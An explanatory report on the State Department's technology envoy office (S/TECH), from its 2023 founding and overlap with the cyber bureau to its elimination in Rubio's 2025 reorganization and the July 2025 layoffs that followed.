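# The State Department's Special Envoy for Critical and Emerging Technology in the 2025 Reorganization

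## What the office did before 2025

The Office of the Special Envoy for Critical and Emerging Technology (S/TECH) coordinated US diplomacy on artificial intelligence, quantum computing and biotechnology. Secretary of State Marco Rubio's 2025 reorganization plan for the State Department called for abolishing the office and moving its functions to the department's cyber bureau. Layoffs followed that July, and accounts differ on what happened to the office's work.

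S/TECH opened on January 3, 2023, under Rubio's predecessor, Antony Blinken. The office was small but covered a broad subject, and several older, larger parts of the department worked on the same technologies.

### How the department is organized

The State Department had around 80,000 employees in September 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Department of State* (2025). About 51,000 were locally employed staff, mostly citizens of the countries where US embassies operate. Most of the Americans belonged to one of two personnel systems, the Foreign Service or the Civil Service. The Foreign Service had about 14,000 people, largely diplomats who rotate between posts every few years. The Civil Service had about 13,000, mostly Washington-based specialists, who can stay with one subject for much of a career.

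The deputy secretaries rank below the Secretary, followed by six under secretaries, most of whom oversee a group of bureaus. The economic under secretary, "E" in department documents, covers economic, energy and environmental affairs, and another covers arms control and international security. An assistant secretary usually heads a bureau, and deputy assistant secretaries run groups of offices within it.

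The Secretary also has offices outside this hierarchy, under the letter "S". The State Department's *Congressional Budget Justification Appendix 1* (2024) described some of them as special-mission offices for "high-priority, sensitive work", including S/TECH and the envoys for climate and the Arctic. The Secretary's offices together had 565 positions, 368 Civil Service and 197 Foreign Service. The budget does not give this breakdown for S/TECH alone.

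### A bureau and an envoy

In a speech at the department's training institute on October 27, 2021, Secretary of State Antony Blinken announced a Bureau of Cyberspace and Digital Policy (CDP) under an ambassador-at-large and a special envoy for critical and emerging technology (*Secretary Antony J. Blinken on the Modernization of American Diplomacy*). He treated cyberspace and new technology as one diplomatic problem. The United States wanted to work with other democracies, "tech by tech, issue by issue", to prevent cyberattacks, keep the internet open, and shape the technical standards that govern new products. The ambassador and the envoy would both report to Deputy Secretary Wendy Sherman "for at least the first year".

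The plan came out of an internal review that Brian McKeon, the deputy secretary for management, had led with Sherman. In his *Opening Statement* to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that same day, McKeon (2021) said the department had examined its priorities and structure on cybersecurity, digital policy and emerging technologies, and was consulting Congress about the result.

Blinken did not explain in the speech why the work needed both a bureau and an envoy. Under his predecessor, Mike Pompeo, the department had proposed a single unit, the Bureau of Cyberspace Security and Emerging Technologies. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the department had not involved other federal agencies in planning that bureau. Months later, in *Cyber Diplomacy* (2021), GAO urged the department to justify the bureau with data and evidence.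 Blinken's team consulted the other agencies in May and June 2021, and then chose a different design. fp21, a group that studies how to reform American foreign policy institutions, noted at the time that the design departed from Pompeo's plan.

CDP had more support in Congress than S/TECH. Senator Angus King praised the announcement of the bureau, as Nextgov reported in *Blinken announces new cyber bureau at State* (2021). King co-chaired the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which had recommended a cyber bureau. CDP opened in April 2022, and S/TECH followed nine months later.

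### Mandate, leadership and size

The department set out the purpose of the new office, S/TECH, in *Establishing the Office of the Special Envoy for Critical and Emerging Technology* (2023). It reasoned that technologies such as AI had become part of the ordinary conduct of foreign policy and that competition to develop them was intensifying. S/TECH would be "a center of expertise and energy" that developed and coordinated policy and dealt with foreign partners on biotechnology, advanced computing, AI and quantum information technologies. It would work closely with the bureaus and offices already handling these subjects, which would continue to do so.

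Official descriptions differ on how much authority S/TECH had. The department's web page *Office of the Special Envoy for Critical and Emerging Technology*, archived in March 2023, called S/TECH its "focal point" for technology competition and for cooperation with allies. It said S/TECH would lead the planning of technology diplomacy but only "helps" coordinate policy. GAO's *Cyber Diplomacy* (2024) said S/TECH "leads" foreign policy and diplomacy on critical and emerging technologies. The difference matters because another office can take over a policy whole from an office that leads it, but when an office only coordinates, much of the work is already done elsewhere.

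Seth Center ran S/TECH from the start. The January 2023 announcement named him deputy envoy, with the job of building the office, but named no special envoy above him. By May 2024 he was acting special envoy. Center was a historian by background. According to Sunnylands' biography *Dr. Seth Center*, he had helped develop the department's framework for cyberspace and emerging technology, and later led the writing of the final report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the government on AI and defense.

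The State Department budget listed 18 positions for S/TECH and about $4.25 million in fiscal year 2023. The department requested the same 18 positions and $4.33 million for fiscal year 2025. These figures count funded positions, including any that were vacant. CDP was several times larger. GAO reported that it had 92 positions and $18 million in fiscal year 2022, and $21 million in fiscal year 2023.

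Two job notices on USAJOBS, the federal hiring site, give an idea of the staff's daily work. One was for a biotechnology expert who would advise on technology competition, build relationships with members of Congress and their staffs, and work with the White House technology team. The other was for someone to work on technology partnerships in multilateral organizations within the Middle East and North Africa. Both jobs required a top secret clearance.

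### The line to the Secretary

GAO found that S/TECH sat within the Office of the Secretary but reported to the deputy secretary through CDP's ambassador-at-large, although the "S" in its name suggests a direct line to the Secretary of State. The step through the ambassador appears in GAO's text but not in its organization chart, which places the bureau and the envoy next to each other under the deputy secretary.

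Ambassador Nathaniel Fick (2023) also told senators, in his *Statement for the Record* for a November 15 hearing, that he oversaw both CDP and S/TECH. S/TECH's place in the Secretary's office gave it standing across the department and kept it from reporting to any one under secretary, but Center did not report directly to Blinken. The head of the cyber bureau was therefore already supervising S/TECH well before anyone proposed merging the two.

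### AI and quantum diplomacy

The clearest recorded example of S/TECH's work is the first high-level U.S.-China meeting on artificial intelligence, held in Geneva on May 14, 2024. Presidents Biden and Xi had agreed in November 2023 that their governments' experts should meet to discuss the risks of advanced AI. Center led the American delegation jointly with Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council, according to the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks on AI* (2024). The delegation also included Commerce Department officials. The Chinese delegation included officials from the foreign and science ministries, the economic planning commission, the internet regulator and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office.

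The two sides compared their approaches to AI safety and risk management, and the Americans raised concerns about misuse of AI, including by China. The White House reported an American commitment to keeping lines of communication open on AI risk, but announced no agreement and no date for a second round. The result was modest, though PBS's *China and U.S. envoys to hold 1st top-level dialogue on artificial intelligence* had presented the meeting beforehand as part of a wider race by governments to work out how to control AI.

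S/TECH also made the American case to much larger groups of countries. In March 2024 the department briefed senior diplomats from 90 countries on AI, and Center spoke on the panel of government officials, according to the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), whose chief executive spoke on another panel. Days later the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on safe, secure and trustworthy AI, though it is unknown how much the briefing contributed to the vote. The briefing fits the approach Center had described a month earlier, when he said AI safety "truly needs to be a global conversation", as quoted in Nextgov's *US has shared AI security interests with ‘every country around the world’* (2024).

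The evidence for the office's role is weaker on quantum technology. From July 28 to 30, 2024, the department hosted officials from Australia, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom in St. Michaels, Maryland. Deputy Secretary Kurt Campbell chaired the meeting. The participants discussed supply chains, joint research and coordinated policy, and said they intended to bring in more countries, according to a State Department (2024) press statement. Sunnylands, the foundation that co-hosted the meeting, called it the start of a Quantum Development Group and credited it with "unprecedented coordination", though it was assessing its own event. Quantum technology was clearly within S/TECH's mandate, so the office was very probably involved in the meeting, but neither account mentions it.

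It is also hard to tell which State Department office handled some of the best-known AI diplomacy of the period. In 2023 the G7 countries issued a code of conduct for AI developers, and governments met at Bletchley Park in England for the first AI safety summit. Daniel Remler, formerly the department's AI coordinator, led negotiations on the G7 code and the summit communiqués and took part in the dialogue with China, according to a notice for Johns Hopkins University's *Lessons in AI Diplomacy* (2026). The notice does not identify the office he worked in. In November 2024 the department also co-hosted the first meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, whose members are government bodies that test AI systems. The Commerce Department's announcement of the meeting credits the State Department as a whole.

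### Who else worked on technology

CDP had the broadest portfolio. GAO counted 37 staff in CDP's international cyberspace security unit, 37 in its communications policy unit, which covered matters such as 5G networks and licensing, and six in its digital freedom unit. The department had built the bureau largely from two existing offices, one for cyber issues and one for communications policy, and had moved all of their positions to CDP along with their work.

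The Office of Science and Technology Cooperation (STC), part of the bureau for oceans, environment and science under the economic under secretary, handled international science agreements. STC worked on research cooperation between governments, while S/TECH focused on competition and strategy, but their officials took part in some of the same events. At the Space Policy Institute's May 2023 seminar, *Science and Technology Diplomacy*, Center gave the keynote and STC's director sat on the panel.

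The Office of the Science and Technology Adviser to the Secretary (STAS) was older than both S/TECH and CDP. Secretary Madeleine Albright created it in 2000, after the National Academy of Sciences called for an independent science adviser. It was meant to anticipate how new science would affect foreign policy, a role close to S/TECH's later remit. In 2021 the department's Office of Inspector General (OIG) found that STAS's leadership changed frequently and that the office did not always coordinate with the rest of the department. STAS had also started a program of regional technology officers abroad without coordinating with the existing regional environmental officers, who also had technology duties.

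The arms control bureau had its own technology projects. In December 2022, it signed a partnership with the University of Maryland's Quantum Technology Center to get technical advice (State Department, 2022). In October 2023, the bureau's assistant secretary, Mallory Stewart, met AI developers and security experts in San Francisco and discussed AI safety and possible arms control for AI (Institute for Security and Technology, *IST Hosts Convening on Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence*, 2023).

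### Where the roles overlapped

Congress wrote some of the overlap into law on December 23, 2022, eleven days before S/TECH opened, when it put the regional technology officers under CDP. Their statutory goals, in the U.S. Code's *Title 22—Foreign Relations and Intercourse*, include shaping diplomatic agreements on critical and emerging technologies and building the department's capacity to handle them. S/TECH's founding statement describes much the same work.

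AI was the clearest case of overlap between CDP and S/TECH. In his Senate testimony, Fick gave one list of topics for both organizations, including AI, quantum computing, biotechnology, undersea cables and data flows, and did not say which organization handled which. At the same hearing, published as the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *U.S. Leadership on Artificial Intelligence in an Era of Strategic Competition* (2024), Senator James Risch said that Congress had created CDP partly to lead work with allies on AI standards and research. In August 2024, it was Fick who told The Washington Times (2024) about the department's plans to meet Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI during the UN General Assembly.

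The Special Competitive Studies Project, a technology policy group, listed CDP, S/TECH, an Office of Critical Technology Protection and the regional technology officers in its *Foreign Policy* as signs that the department was building capacity. Center had worked for the group before he joined S/TECH. Department officials told GAO that roles on cyber issues were "deliberately shared and complementary", and that they decided case by case who was responsible when several bureaus were involved.

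In April 2025, GAO again listed defining roles on overlapping issues among CDP's main challenges. Latesha Love-Grayer, a GAO director, repeated the point in remarks quoted in Nextgov's *Watchdog cites potential improvements for State’s cyber diplomacy office amid agency reorg* (2025). The finding supports the general complaint that the department had too many offices working on technology. It is weaker as a case against S/TECH in particular, because GAO's 2024 example involved two other offices, CDP's digital freedom unit and the human rights bureau, which both worked on free speech online.

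## What the official documents planned

### The April chart

Rubio announced the reorganization on April 22, 2025, and the department published a new organizational chart the same day. The chart did not include S/TECH. According to FedScoop's *State Department reorganization impacts science, cyber bureaus*, it also dropped STAS as a standalone office, placed CDP under the economic under secretary instead of the deputy secretary, and added a bureau for emerging threats. The chart was labeled "as of July 1, 2025".

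Adam Segal, who directed the Council on Foreign Relations' program on digital and cyberspace policy, noticed the gap. The trade publication Cybersecurity Dive described it as the "apparent dissolution" of S/TECH. The chart did not show whether the department meant to end the office's work or move it, and the department did not explain which offices it was closing and which it was merging. When FedScoop asked whether another office would take over STAS's advisory work, the department declined to answer. Its spokeswoman, Tammy Bruce, described the reorganization as "a roadmap" and said nobody was being fired that day.

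### Notification 25-032

The State Department gave a fuller answer on May 29 in its formal notice to Congress, the *Congressional Notification Transmittal Letter* (2025), number 25-032. The letter went to four committees and two subcommittees and covers more than 300 bureaus and offices. Its attachments include organizational charts, a table showing what would happen to each office, estimated funding changes and a report on CDP.

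S/TECH's absence in April proved little, because the chart of the existing department does not name S/TECH either. That chart has a single box for all special envoys and special representatives, and the chart of the proposed department omits that box.

S/TECH itself comes up in four places in the notification. All four send its work to CDP, but the wording differs:

- In the part on the Secretary's offices, the department wrote that it would eliminate or merge several "redundant" special envoy offices. It gave S/TECH as an example: the office would be eliminated and its functions realigned to CDP.
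- In the part on the economic under secretary, S/TECH, STC and STAS would all be eliminated and their functions realigned to CDP. The next sentence has "these offices" reporting to a new deputy assistant secretary for critical and emerging technologies, as if they would still exist.
- In the table of offices, the entry for S/TECH is "Merge office into" CDP. STC has a harsher entry, "Abolish office and transfer continuing functions", and the climate envoy's office has only "Abolish office".
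- In the report on CDP, the bureau would gain the functions "and certain personnel" of S/TECH and STAS, but only the functions of STC.

The phrase "certain personnel" is the closest the notification comes to a commitment about S/TECH's staff. The department uses "realign" for moving either a function or a position to another office, and a function can move without the people who perform it. Elsewhere in the notification, the department stated explicitly that positions would move too. For example, it listed how many finance and IT positions would leave the legal adviser's executive office and where they would go, but it gave no number for S/TECH.

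The proposed organization chart for CDP shows an Office of Emerging & Critical Technology Policy; an Office of S&T Investment, Innovation, and Cooperation; and a unit for bilateral and multilateral affairs. The first office's name is close to S/TECH's and the second's is close to STC's, so they were probably the intended successors, although the department did not specify which new offices would replace which old ones. The chart does not show the new deputy assistant secretary.

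CDP would also lose much of its existing work. Its three cybersecurity offices, which made up one of its two largest units, would go to a new Bureau of Emerging Threats under the arms control under secretary. The digital freedom office would go to the public diplomacy under secretary, and three communications policy offices would merge into one. S/TECH's functions would therefore move into a bureau with a narrower and more commercial mission than it had under Fick.

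The notification contradicts itself on where STC's work would go. In one passage, it goes to CDP. In another, a few lines later, STC and two other offices close and their functions go to "other offices in OES as appropriate". OES is the oceans, environment and science bureau, where STC already sat. CDP is the likelier destination, because the report on CDP also names it and the new bureau chart has an office for science and technology cooperation.

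The text and the department-wide chart call the new threats bureau the Bureau of Emerging Threats, but its own chart is titled "Bureau of Emerging Technology". This second slip was probably a drafting error, but it is confusing because the plan had just given emerging technology to CDP.

### Where AI would go

The plan would divide work on artificial intelligence (AI), for example. The State Department did not mention AI by name in its plans for CDP. The bureau would take on AI policy only as part of S/TECH's functions, which had included AI from the start. It would handle AI alongside quantum computing and biotechnology, and would emphasize promoting American companies and technical standards.

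The Bureau of Emerging Threats would handle the dangers of AI. The department listed AI among the bureau's subjects, along with lethal autonomous weapons, the militarization of space and engineered bioweapons. The bureau would take in the three cybersecurity offices from CDP and the Office of Emerging Security Challenges from the existing arms control bureau.

Under the plan, a third bureau, for arms control and nonproliferation, would be responsible for keeping sensitive technology out of rivals' hands. Four of its offices would cover counterproliferation, sanctions, technology protection and export controls. One of the four, the Office of Critical Technology Protection, would become the Office of Countering Technological Competition.

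Staff in several bureaus who worked on the department's own use of AI would move to the technology bureau that runs the department's computer systems.

In talks like those held with China in Geneva in 2024, the plan would give CDP a claim to the discussion of AI safety and the Bureau of Emerging Threats a claim to the American concerns about misuse. If the talks turned to export controls on advanced chips, the arms control and nonproliferation bureau would also have a claim. CDP would answer to the economic under secretary and the other two bureaus to the arms control under secretary, so a dispute between CDP and either of the others could go as high as the deputy secretary.

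Some of this division already existed. The arms control side of the department had worked on AI before 2025, and the department already had a technology protection office. The plan would remove the boundaries between S/TECH, CDP, STC and STAS, and separate digital policy from cybersecurity, two areas CDP had handled together since 2022.

### Planned cuts and funding

The State Department planned to reduce its domestic workforce by up to 3,448 people from its May 4, 2025, level. Up to 1,873 would leave through a reduction in force (RIF), the government's formal procedure for layoffs that abolish positions. The rest had already indicated they would leave voluntarily. The department broke down the figures by "family", meaning an under secretary's group of bureaus or the offices around the Secretary.

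| Family | Baseline staff | Planned RIFs | Voluntary departures | Total reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economic | 709 | 198 | 99 | 297 (42%) |
| Secretary's offices | 2,070 | 51 | 189 | 240 (12%) |
| Arms control | 1,099 | 141 | 104 | 245 (22%) |
| Human rights and foreign assistance | 767 | 386 | 145 | 531 (69%) |
| All domestic staff | 18,730 | 1,873 | 1,575 | 3,448 (18%) |

The economic family would lose the second-largest share of its staff, after the human rights and foreign assistance family. Layoffs alone would cut about 28 percent of the economic family's staff, compared with about 2.5 percent in the Secretary's offices. S/TECH was moving from the Secretary's offices to the economic family, and the table does not show in which group the department counted S/TECH's employees. The percentages are averages across large groups, so they cannot be used to estimate the likelihood of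 layoffs in a small office.

The department exempted passport and visa operations, law enforcement agents in diplomatic security, and the country desks in the regional bureaus from the cuts. The cuts would fall mainly on "non-core functions, duplicative or redundant offices", and on offices where centralizing work could save money. In the same document, the department used S/TECH as an example of a redundant office, so its staff had reason to worry even though the plan promised to keep the office's functions.

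The funding table has no separate line for S/TECH. CDP would give up about $19.5 million and receive about $4.1 million, a net loss of $15.4 million. GAO had put CDP's whole budget at $21 million in fiscal year 2023, though GAO's figure and the table's may not cover the same costs.

The $4.1 million is slightly less than the $4.33 million the department had requested for S/TECH alone for fiscal year 2025, even though CDP was to absorb the work of three offices. This suggests that the department expected the combined operation to be smaller than the sum of its parts, but this is not certain because the table does not trace money from one office to another. For instance, the Bureau of Emerging Threats would receive $11.1 million, exactly the amount listed as leaving the old arms control bureau, so it is unclear where the money for CDP's departing cybersecurity offices would go.

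### The department's reasons

Rubio argued in April that the department was "bloated, bureaucratic, and unable to perform its essential diplomatic mission", FedScoop reported. In the notification, the State Department argued that its domestic operations had multiplied over 25 years into offices with "unclear, overlapping, or duplicative mandates", and that this slowed its response to crises. It planned to close offices that no law required if they duplicated other offices or did not serve core foreign policy goals.

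The department argued more specifically that moving special envoys' offices into the bureaus would keep their work in line with that of the diplomats responsible for a region or a subject. This argument only partly fits S/TECH. The department described special envoy offices as reporting directly to the Secretary, but GAO and Fick had both described S/TECH as already working under the head of CDP. Merging S/TECH and CDP would therefore change less than the notification implies.

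The department gave an economic reason for moving CDP. The economic under secretary promotes American business abroad, and CDP promotes American technology and technical standards. The department reasoned that putting this work under one official would make technology part of its ordinary trade and commercial diplomacy. The report on CDP claimed that the change would "elevate" the bureau's central functions, although the bureau would report one level lower, to an under secretary instead of the deputy secretary. The department presumably meant that CDP would gain influence from its closer ties to trade policy.

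The evidence for the department's case is mixed. GAO had found unclear roles among the offices working on cyber and technology issues, and having four offices with overlapping technology mandates is hard to defend. But the department gave no example of a negotiation or decision that had been delayed or confused by having S/TECH as a separate office. It also did not explain why it would address overlap in technology policy by breaking up the bureau that handled most of it.

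### Objections to the design

Critics focused on that last point. Chris Painter, the top U.S. cyber diplomat from 2011 to 2017, told Cybersecurity Dive in April that the economic under secretary's group was "not a place for hard security issues" and that such issues would probably get less attention there. He also opposed splitting CDP's responsibilities between two bureaus with different chains of command, and predicted "conflicting policies and turf battles".

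Segal also criticized the split, arguing that it made no sense to separate countering cyber threats from building digital networks with other countries because the two support each other. He expected the plan to bring back the fragmentation that CDP was partly meant to fix.

Painter and Segal were responding to the April announcement, before the notification set out which offices would go where. The details answered one of Painter's objections and strengthened the other. CDP's main cybersecurity offices would not stay under the economic under secretary, so hard security issues would be handled by security officials. But the bureau would be divided, as both men had warned. Keeping it whole and above the under secretaries, where it already was, would have met both objections.

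Neither man argued in his published comments that S/TECH should remain separate from CDP. Segal noted S/TECH's disappearance, but he criticized the division of the cyber bureau. The merger of S/TECH into CDP was less disputed than that division, and Segal's worry about fragmentation could even support it. The stronger objection to the plan for S/TECH is that its work would join CDP just as CDP lost its security staff and its place under the deputy secretary.

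### What the law required

Accounts differ on how much say Congress had. Cybersecurity Dive reported that Congress must by law approve any restructuring of the department. In a May 16 letter to Rubio, the House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats (2025) made the narrower claim that the law requires consultation with Congress on any reorganization plan, and that several of the proposed actions "could require legislative approval". Their version is safer to rely on because they opposed the plan and had reason to state the requirement as strongly as they could. The State Department likewise treated its duty as notifying Congress, citing provisions of the 2024 appropriations act, which Congress had carried forward into 2025, and a 1956 law on the department's basic authorities.

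CDP had more legal protection than S/TECH because Congress had written the bureau's responsibilities into the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2023, using language from the Cyber Diplomacy Act. Gregory Meeks, the top Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, had co-sponsored that bill with Michael McCaul, a Republican who later chaired the committee. Painter told Cybersecurity Dive that the new plan was "the opposite of what was mandated".

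The department sent Congress the separate report on CDP to justify the bureau's new reporting line. The report concluded that the change would help the head of CDP carry out the bureau's statutory functions. It also described consultations with affected bureaus, under secretaries and staff, and briefings for Congress. The department wrote only that Rubio, who was also serving as national security adviser, had considered the interests of other federal agencies, and it named none that it had consulted. GAO had faulted Pompeo's plan for a cyber bureau on similar grounds.

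S/TECH appears to have had no basis in statute. The department created it by announcement under Blinken, and the 2025 notification mentions no legal duties for it, though it does for other offices. For example, the office for sanctions coordination would still report directly to the Secretary "for statutory functions", and the legal adviser would take over the statutory functions of the global criminal justice office. If S/TECH had no such duties, the department could abolish it without a change in the law, as long as it met the notice and consultation requirements.

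Democrats on the House Foreign Affairs Committee argued that the department had not met these requirements. Meeks and eight colleagues complained that the department had told the committee about the April plan only 20 minutes before publishing it. At a briefing on April 28, officials could not explain how they had chosen the targets for cuts. Committee staff sent written questions the next day and were still waiting for answers when the members wrote their letter.

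The letter did not mention S/TECH, but its first requests would have covered the office. The members asked for lists of the 132 offices the department planned to eliminate and the 138 it planned to move, with the reasoning behind each list. They also asked which 700 positions it would cut, which 600 it would transfer, and where each of those 600 would go. They set a deadline of May 20.

The notification, which came nine days after that deadline, listed what was planned for each office, usually in a single line and without a reason specific to that office. It did not list the individual positions that would be moved or eliminated. The State Department said it would provide more information on how staff would be reallocated in later briefings and notifications, and that it had no current plans to ask Congress to change the law.

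## What staff and reporters said about the July 2025 layoffs

### From the injunction to the notices

A court case held up the layoffs for several weeks. Judge Susan Illston of the federal district court in San Francisco had barred widespread layoffs under an executive order that President Trump issued in February. On June 13 she rejected the administration's argument that the State Department's cuts were unrelated to that order and told the department to hold back notices it planned to send the next day, according to Bloomberg Government's *Judge Says State Department Firings Violate Injunction* (2025). On July 8 the Supreme Court lifted her injunction, which let the layoffs begin while lawsuits over their legality continued.

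On July 11, the department sent layoff notices to 1,107 members of the Civil Service and 246 of the Foreign Service, all in domestic jobs, according to a senior official cited in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *State Department lays off over 1,300 employees under Trump administration plan*. The employees lost access to headquarters and their email at 5 p.m. that day. Most of the civil servants would formally lose their jobs after 60 days. The Foreign Service officers went on administrative leave immediately and would lose their jobs after 120 days.

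The department laid off 1,353 people, well below the maximum of 1,873 it had given Congress. The technology offices still lost more people than their staff had expected, and how the department chose whom to dismiss may help explain why. Defense One (2025) reported that in June the department had rewritten its layoff rules and created nearly 800 new "competitive areas", the units within which employees compete to keep their jobs. If a unit is a single small office and that office closes, seniority doesn't protect anyone in it.

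*State Dept. layoffs led by team of outsiders willing to ‘break stuff’*, a Washington Post investigation by Taylor, Natanson and Hudson, reported that layoffs depended mainly on where a person worked on May 29, the date of the notification to Congress. Some people who had since accepted other jobs in the department lost them because of the office they were leaving. Personnel staff asked for a later date, but political appointees refused. Under this rule, the plan to move S/TECH's functions to CDP would not by itself have protected S/TECH's employees, because on May 29 they still belonged to an office marked for closure.

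### Losses in each office

The department dismissed all five civil servants in S/TECH, three people familiar with the matter told Cybersecurity Dive. Some Foreign Service officers remained, and it was unclear what would happen to them. They had probably not received layoff notices, since officers who received them went on leave immediately.

Five dismissals are few compared with the 18 positions in S/TECH's budget, but some of those positions may have been vacant, and there is no public count of how many people worked there in July. The dismissed employees were also the most likely to have long experience with one technology, since Foreign Service officers rotate between assignments.

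STC closed entirely. Two of its dismissed employees estimated that it lost roughly 17 people, including contractors who were still working for the time being, according to FedScoop's *State Department layoffs cut science, tech offices deeper than anticipated*. McKenzie (2025) reported in *State Department Poised to Close S&T Cooperation Office* that STC had about 20 staff that spring, and that managers had told them in late April that their office would probably close.

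Cybersecurity Dive, citing three people familiar with the matter, reported that CDP lost nine to 11 people. They included five of the eight people working on bilateral and regional affairs, two in the strategy office, and Liesyl Franz, the deputy assistant secretary for international cyberspace security. Nextgov/FCW's *State Department cuts hit cyber diplomats doing international engagements* gave similar figures for the two offices, based on a current official, a former official and an unofficial tally of the layoffs. It described the five people from bilateral affairs as about half the team, which would mean a team of about ten people rather than eight.

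Two people told Nextgov/FCW that Franz had received a termination notice, while a third said she was on administrative leave. Cybersecurity Dive reported that her dismissal was not yet final because she belonged to the Senior Executive Service, the government's senior career managers, and could appeal.

The losses were roughly a tenth of the 92 positions GAO had counted at CDP in fiscal year 2022. But they were concentrated in the team that dealt directly with other governments, and the department also reassigned the bureau's acting head, Jennifer Bachus. None of these outlets gave a figure for STAS.

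### The staff CDP expected to receive

A former official told Nextgov/FCW that CDP was preparing to absorb staff from S/TECH and STC, including AI specialists and quantum computing scientists with doctorates. The layoffs then largely eliminated both offices, and CDP was still due to inherit their work without many of the people who knew how to do it.

For STC, this matched the written plan, under which CDP was to receive only the office's functions. For S/TECH, CDP was to receive functions "and certain personnel". The department could dismiss all five civil servants without strictly violating the plan, because "certain" might mean only a few people, or only Foreign Service officers. But the people who spoke to FedScoop had expected S/TECH's positions to move to CDP, and one said that most of the subject matter experts had instead lost their jobs.

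All three of FedScoop's anonymous sources said that, in some cases, STC staff had handed their responsibilities to colleagues in other units, then learned on July 11 that some of those colleagues were also losing their jobs. This is stronger evidence of a failed transfer than general complaints about lost expertise, because it describes what staff did before they knew those colleagues would be laid off.

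It is less clear where all the lost specialists had worked. An STC employee told McKenzie in May that some of the government's foremost quantum and biotechnology experts were at STC, so some of the quantum scientists CDP had expected may have come from STC rather than S/TECH. There is no published count of the AI specialists or quantum scientists dismissed.

### How reliable the accounts are

Most of this evidence comes from anonymous sources, many of whom had a personal stake. All three officials who spoke anonymously to FedScoop had lost their jobs in the layoffs. They had good reason to emphasize the damage, but they also knew firsthand who had received notices.

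The outlets agree on the main point, that the department dismissed technology specialists whom CDP had expected to receive, but their reports are not fully independent. The Washington Post reported the loss of the scientists first, on July 14, and Nextgov/FCW credited that report. The same people may also have spoken to several reporters. Still, Nextgov/FCW drew on a tally as well as interviews, and the counts for CDP's individual offices are close enough to be credible.

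Merry Walker, a Foreign Service officer who had worked at S/TECH, told FedScoop on the record that the layoffs had hit AI teams, but she did not specify which ones. Brian Street, CDP's former deputy director for communications and congressional relations, discussed his dismissal in the newsletter article *Tech Diplomacy, Interrupted* (2026). He was very likely one of the two people the strategy office lost. His account supports the reporting on CDP but does not help establish what happened at S/TECH.

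CyberScoop's opinion article *By gutting its cyber staff, State Department ignores congressional directives* also described the dismissal of AI and quantum experts who had been due to join CDP. It gave CDP's own losses as "at least a half dozen", which is less precise than the other counts but consistent with them. The article cited no new source for the claim about the experts, so it adds little independent support.

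### Reactions and replies

Walker told FedScoop that she had seen the logic in reorganizing the technology offices when the department previewed its plans, because some of their work was redundant. But she was surprised by the choice of people to dismiss. The administration had called AI a priority and was about to publish an AI Action Plan that she expected to include international strategies, and she argued that carrying out White House policy takes "operational staff".

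Cole Donovan was more worried about science agreements. He had worked at STC for ten years and was then an associate director at the Federation of American Scientists, a science policy group. He told McKenzie that federal law requires agencies to consult the State Department before entering international agreements, and that STC reviewed all science-related agreements except those on space. He warned that losing this routine review could interrupt research partnerships and even the exchange of emergency information after natural disasters.

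McKenzie listed Japan, Egypt, Indonesia and Singapore among the countries whose science agreements with the United States would expire within 12 to 18 months. Some agreements would renew automatically, but those with China and the European Union would not. An STC employee argued that even automatic renewal was a problem, because without the office the United States would lose its chance to negotiate better terms on research security and access to data.

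After the layoffs, Donovan told FedScoop that cuts this deep might mean the department planned to withdraw from science treaties and agreements. But the notification assigned STC's continuing functions to CDP, which does not support that reading. His simpler and stronger argument was that he saw no rational reason to cut the offices so deeply if the department expected the same workload.

Others doubted that the department could replace the people it had lost. The former official who spoke to Nextgov/FCW said specialists in these fields could earn far more in the private sector. One of the dismissed diplomats told FedScoop that the government had "eviscerated its best international expertise".

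A State Department spokesperson told FedScoop that the layoffs were "tailored to preserve critical core functions" and that the department was keeping mission-critical work and personnel and integrating them elsewhere. The spokesperson said many of the closed offices had an outdated purpose, had strayed from their original one or were "simply duplicative".

The spokesperson's reply leaves unclear what happened to S/TECH's work. The spokesperson said the layoffs would not affect security, consular services or regional desks, but did not mention technology diplomacy or say how many technology specialists had kept their jobs. "Outdated" is an odd description of an office that had opened only two and a half years earlier. The charge of duplication is better supported, since S/TECH and CDP overlapped, and Walker partly agreed with it.

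Rubio defended the layoffs the day before the notices went out, telling reporters that some of the cuts were to "positions that are being eliminated, not people". He reasoned that a department that closes a bureau no longer needs its positions. That argument holds when the office's work ends too, but it is weaker for S/TECH, whose functions the department had promised to continue.

Jeremy Lewin, a political appointee who helped lead the reorganization, conceded to Taylor and colleagues that layoffs are "blunt instruments" and that mistakes had happened, but he called these the most orderly in history. The department acknowledged "discrepancies" in up to 3 percent of the layoff notices and withdrew some notices, but the withdrawals that officials described were in the bureaus for Africa and for South and Central Asia.

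### The exit survey

Donovan tried to record what the departing specialists knew. The Federation of American Scientists' *State Department Technical Diplomacy Debrief* invited newly departed staff to describe which parts of science and technology policymaking worked, which failed and why. Responses were due by July 31, 2025. The federation promised to combine and anonymize them, and said it might include them in a public report.

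Donovan told FedScoop that he planned to share the findings in August. The federation does not appear to have published them, and Donovan has since left. The Federation of American Scientists' *Associate Director, S&T Ecosystem Development* lists his publications through April 2026 and includes no report on the survey. The closest is a memo on why coordination between agencies often fails, but it concerns federal research spending. The survey would have been the most systematic evidence of what the department lost. Without it, the public record consists mostly of a few interviews given within days of the layoffs.

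### Courts, Congress and rehiring

Most of the civil servants who received notices in July lost their jobs in September 2025, according to Government Executive's *After confusion, State will move forward with hundreds of layoffs* (2026). S/TECH's five were probably among them, though no one has reported their departure dates. Foreign Service officers had a longer notice period, which was still running when a government shutdown began on October 1, and a court order delayed their dismissals further.

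The law that ended the shutdown on November 12 barred agencies from using federal money to "initiate, carry out, implement, or otherwise notice a reduction in force" through January 30, 2026. The State Department nevertheless told the remaining employees that it would dismiss them on December 5. Judge Illston blocked the dismissals the day before (Heckman, 2025, *Judge blocks State Department layoffs, as unions seek to reverse RIFs*).

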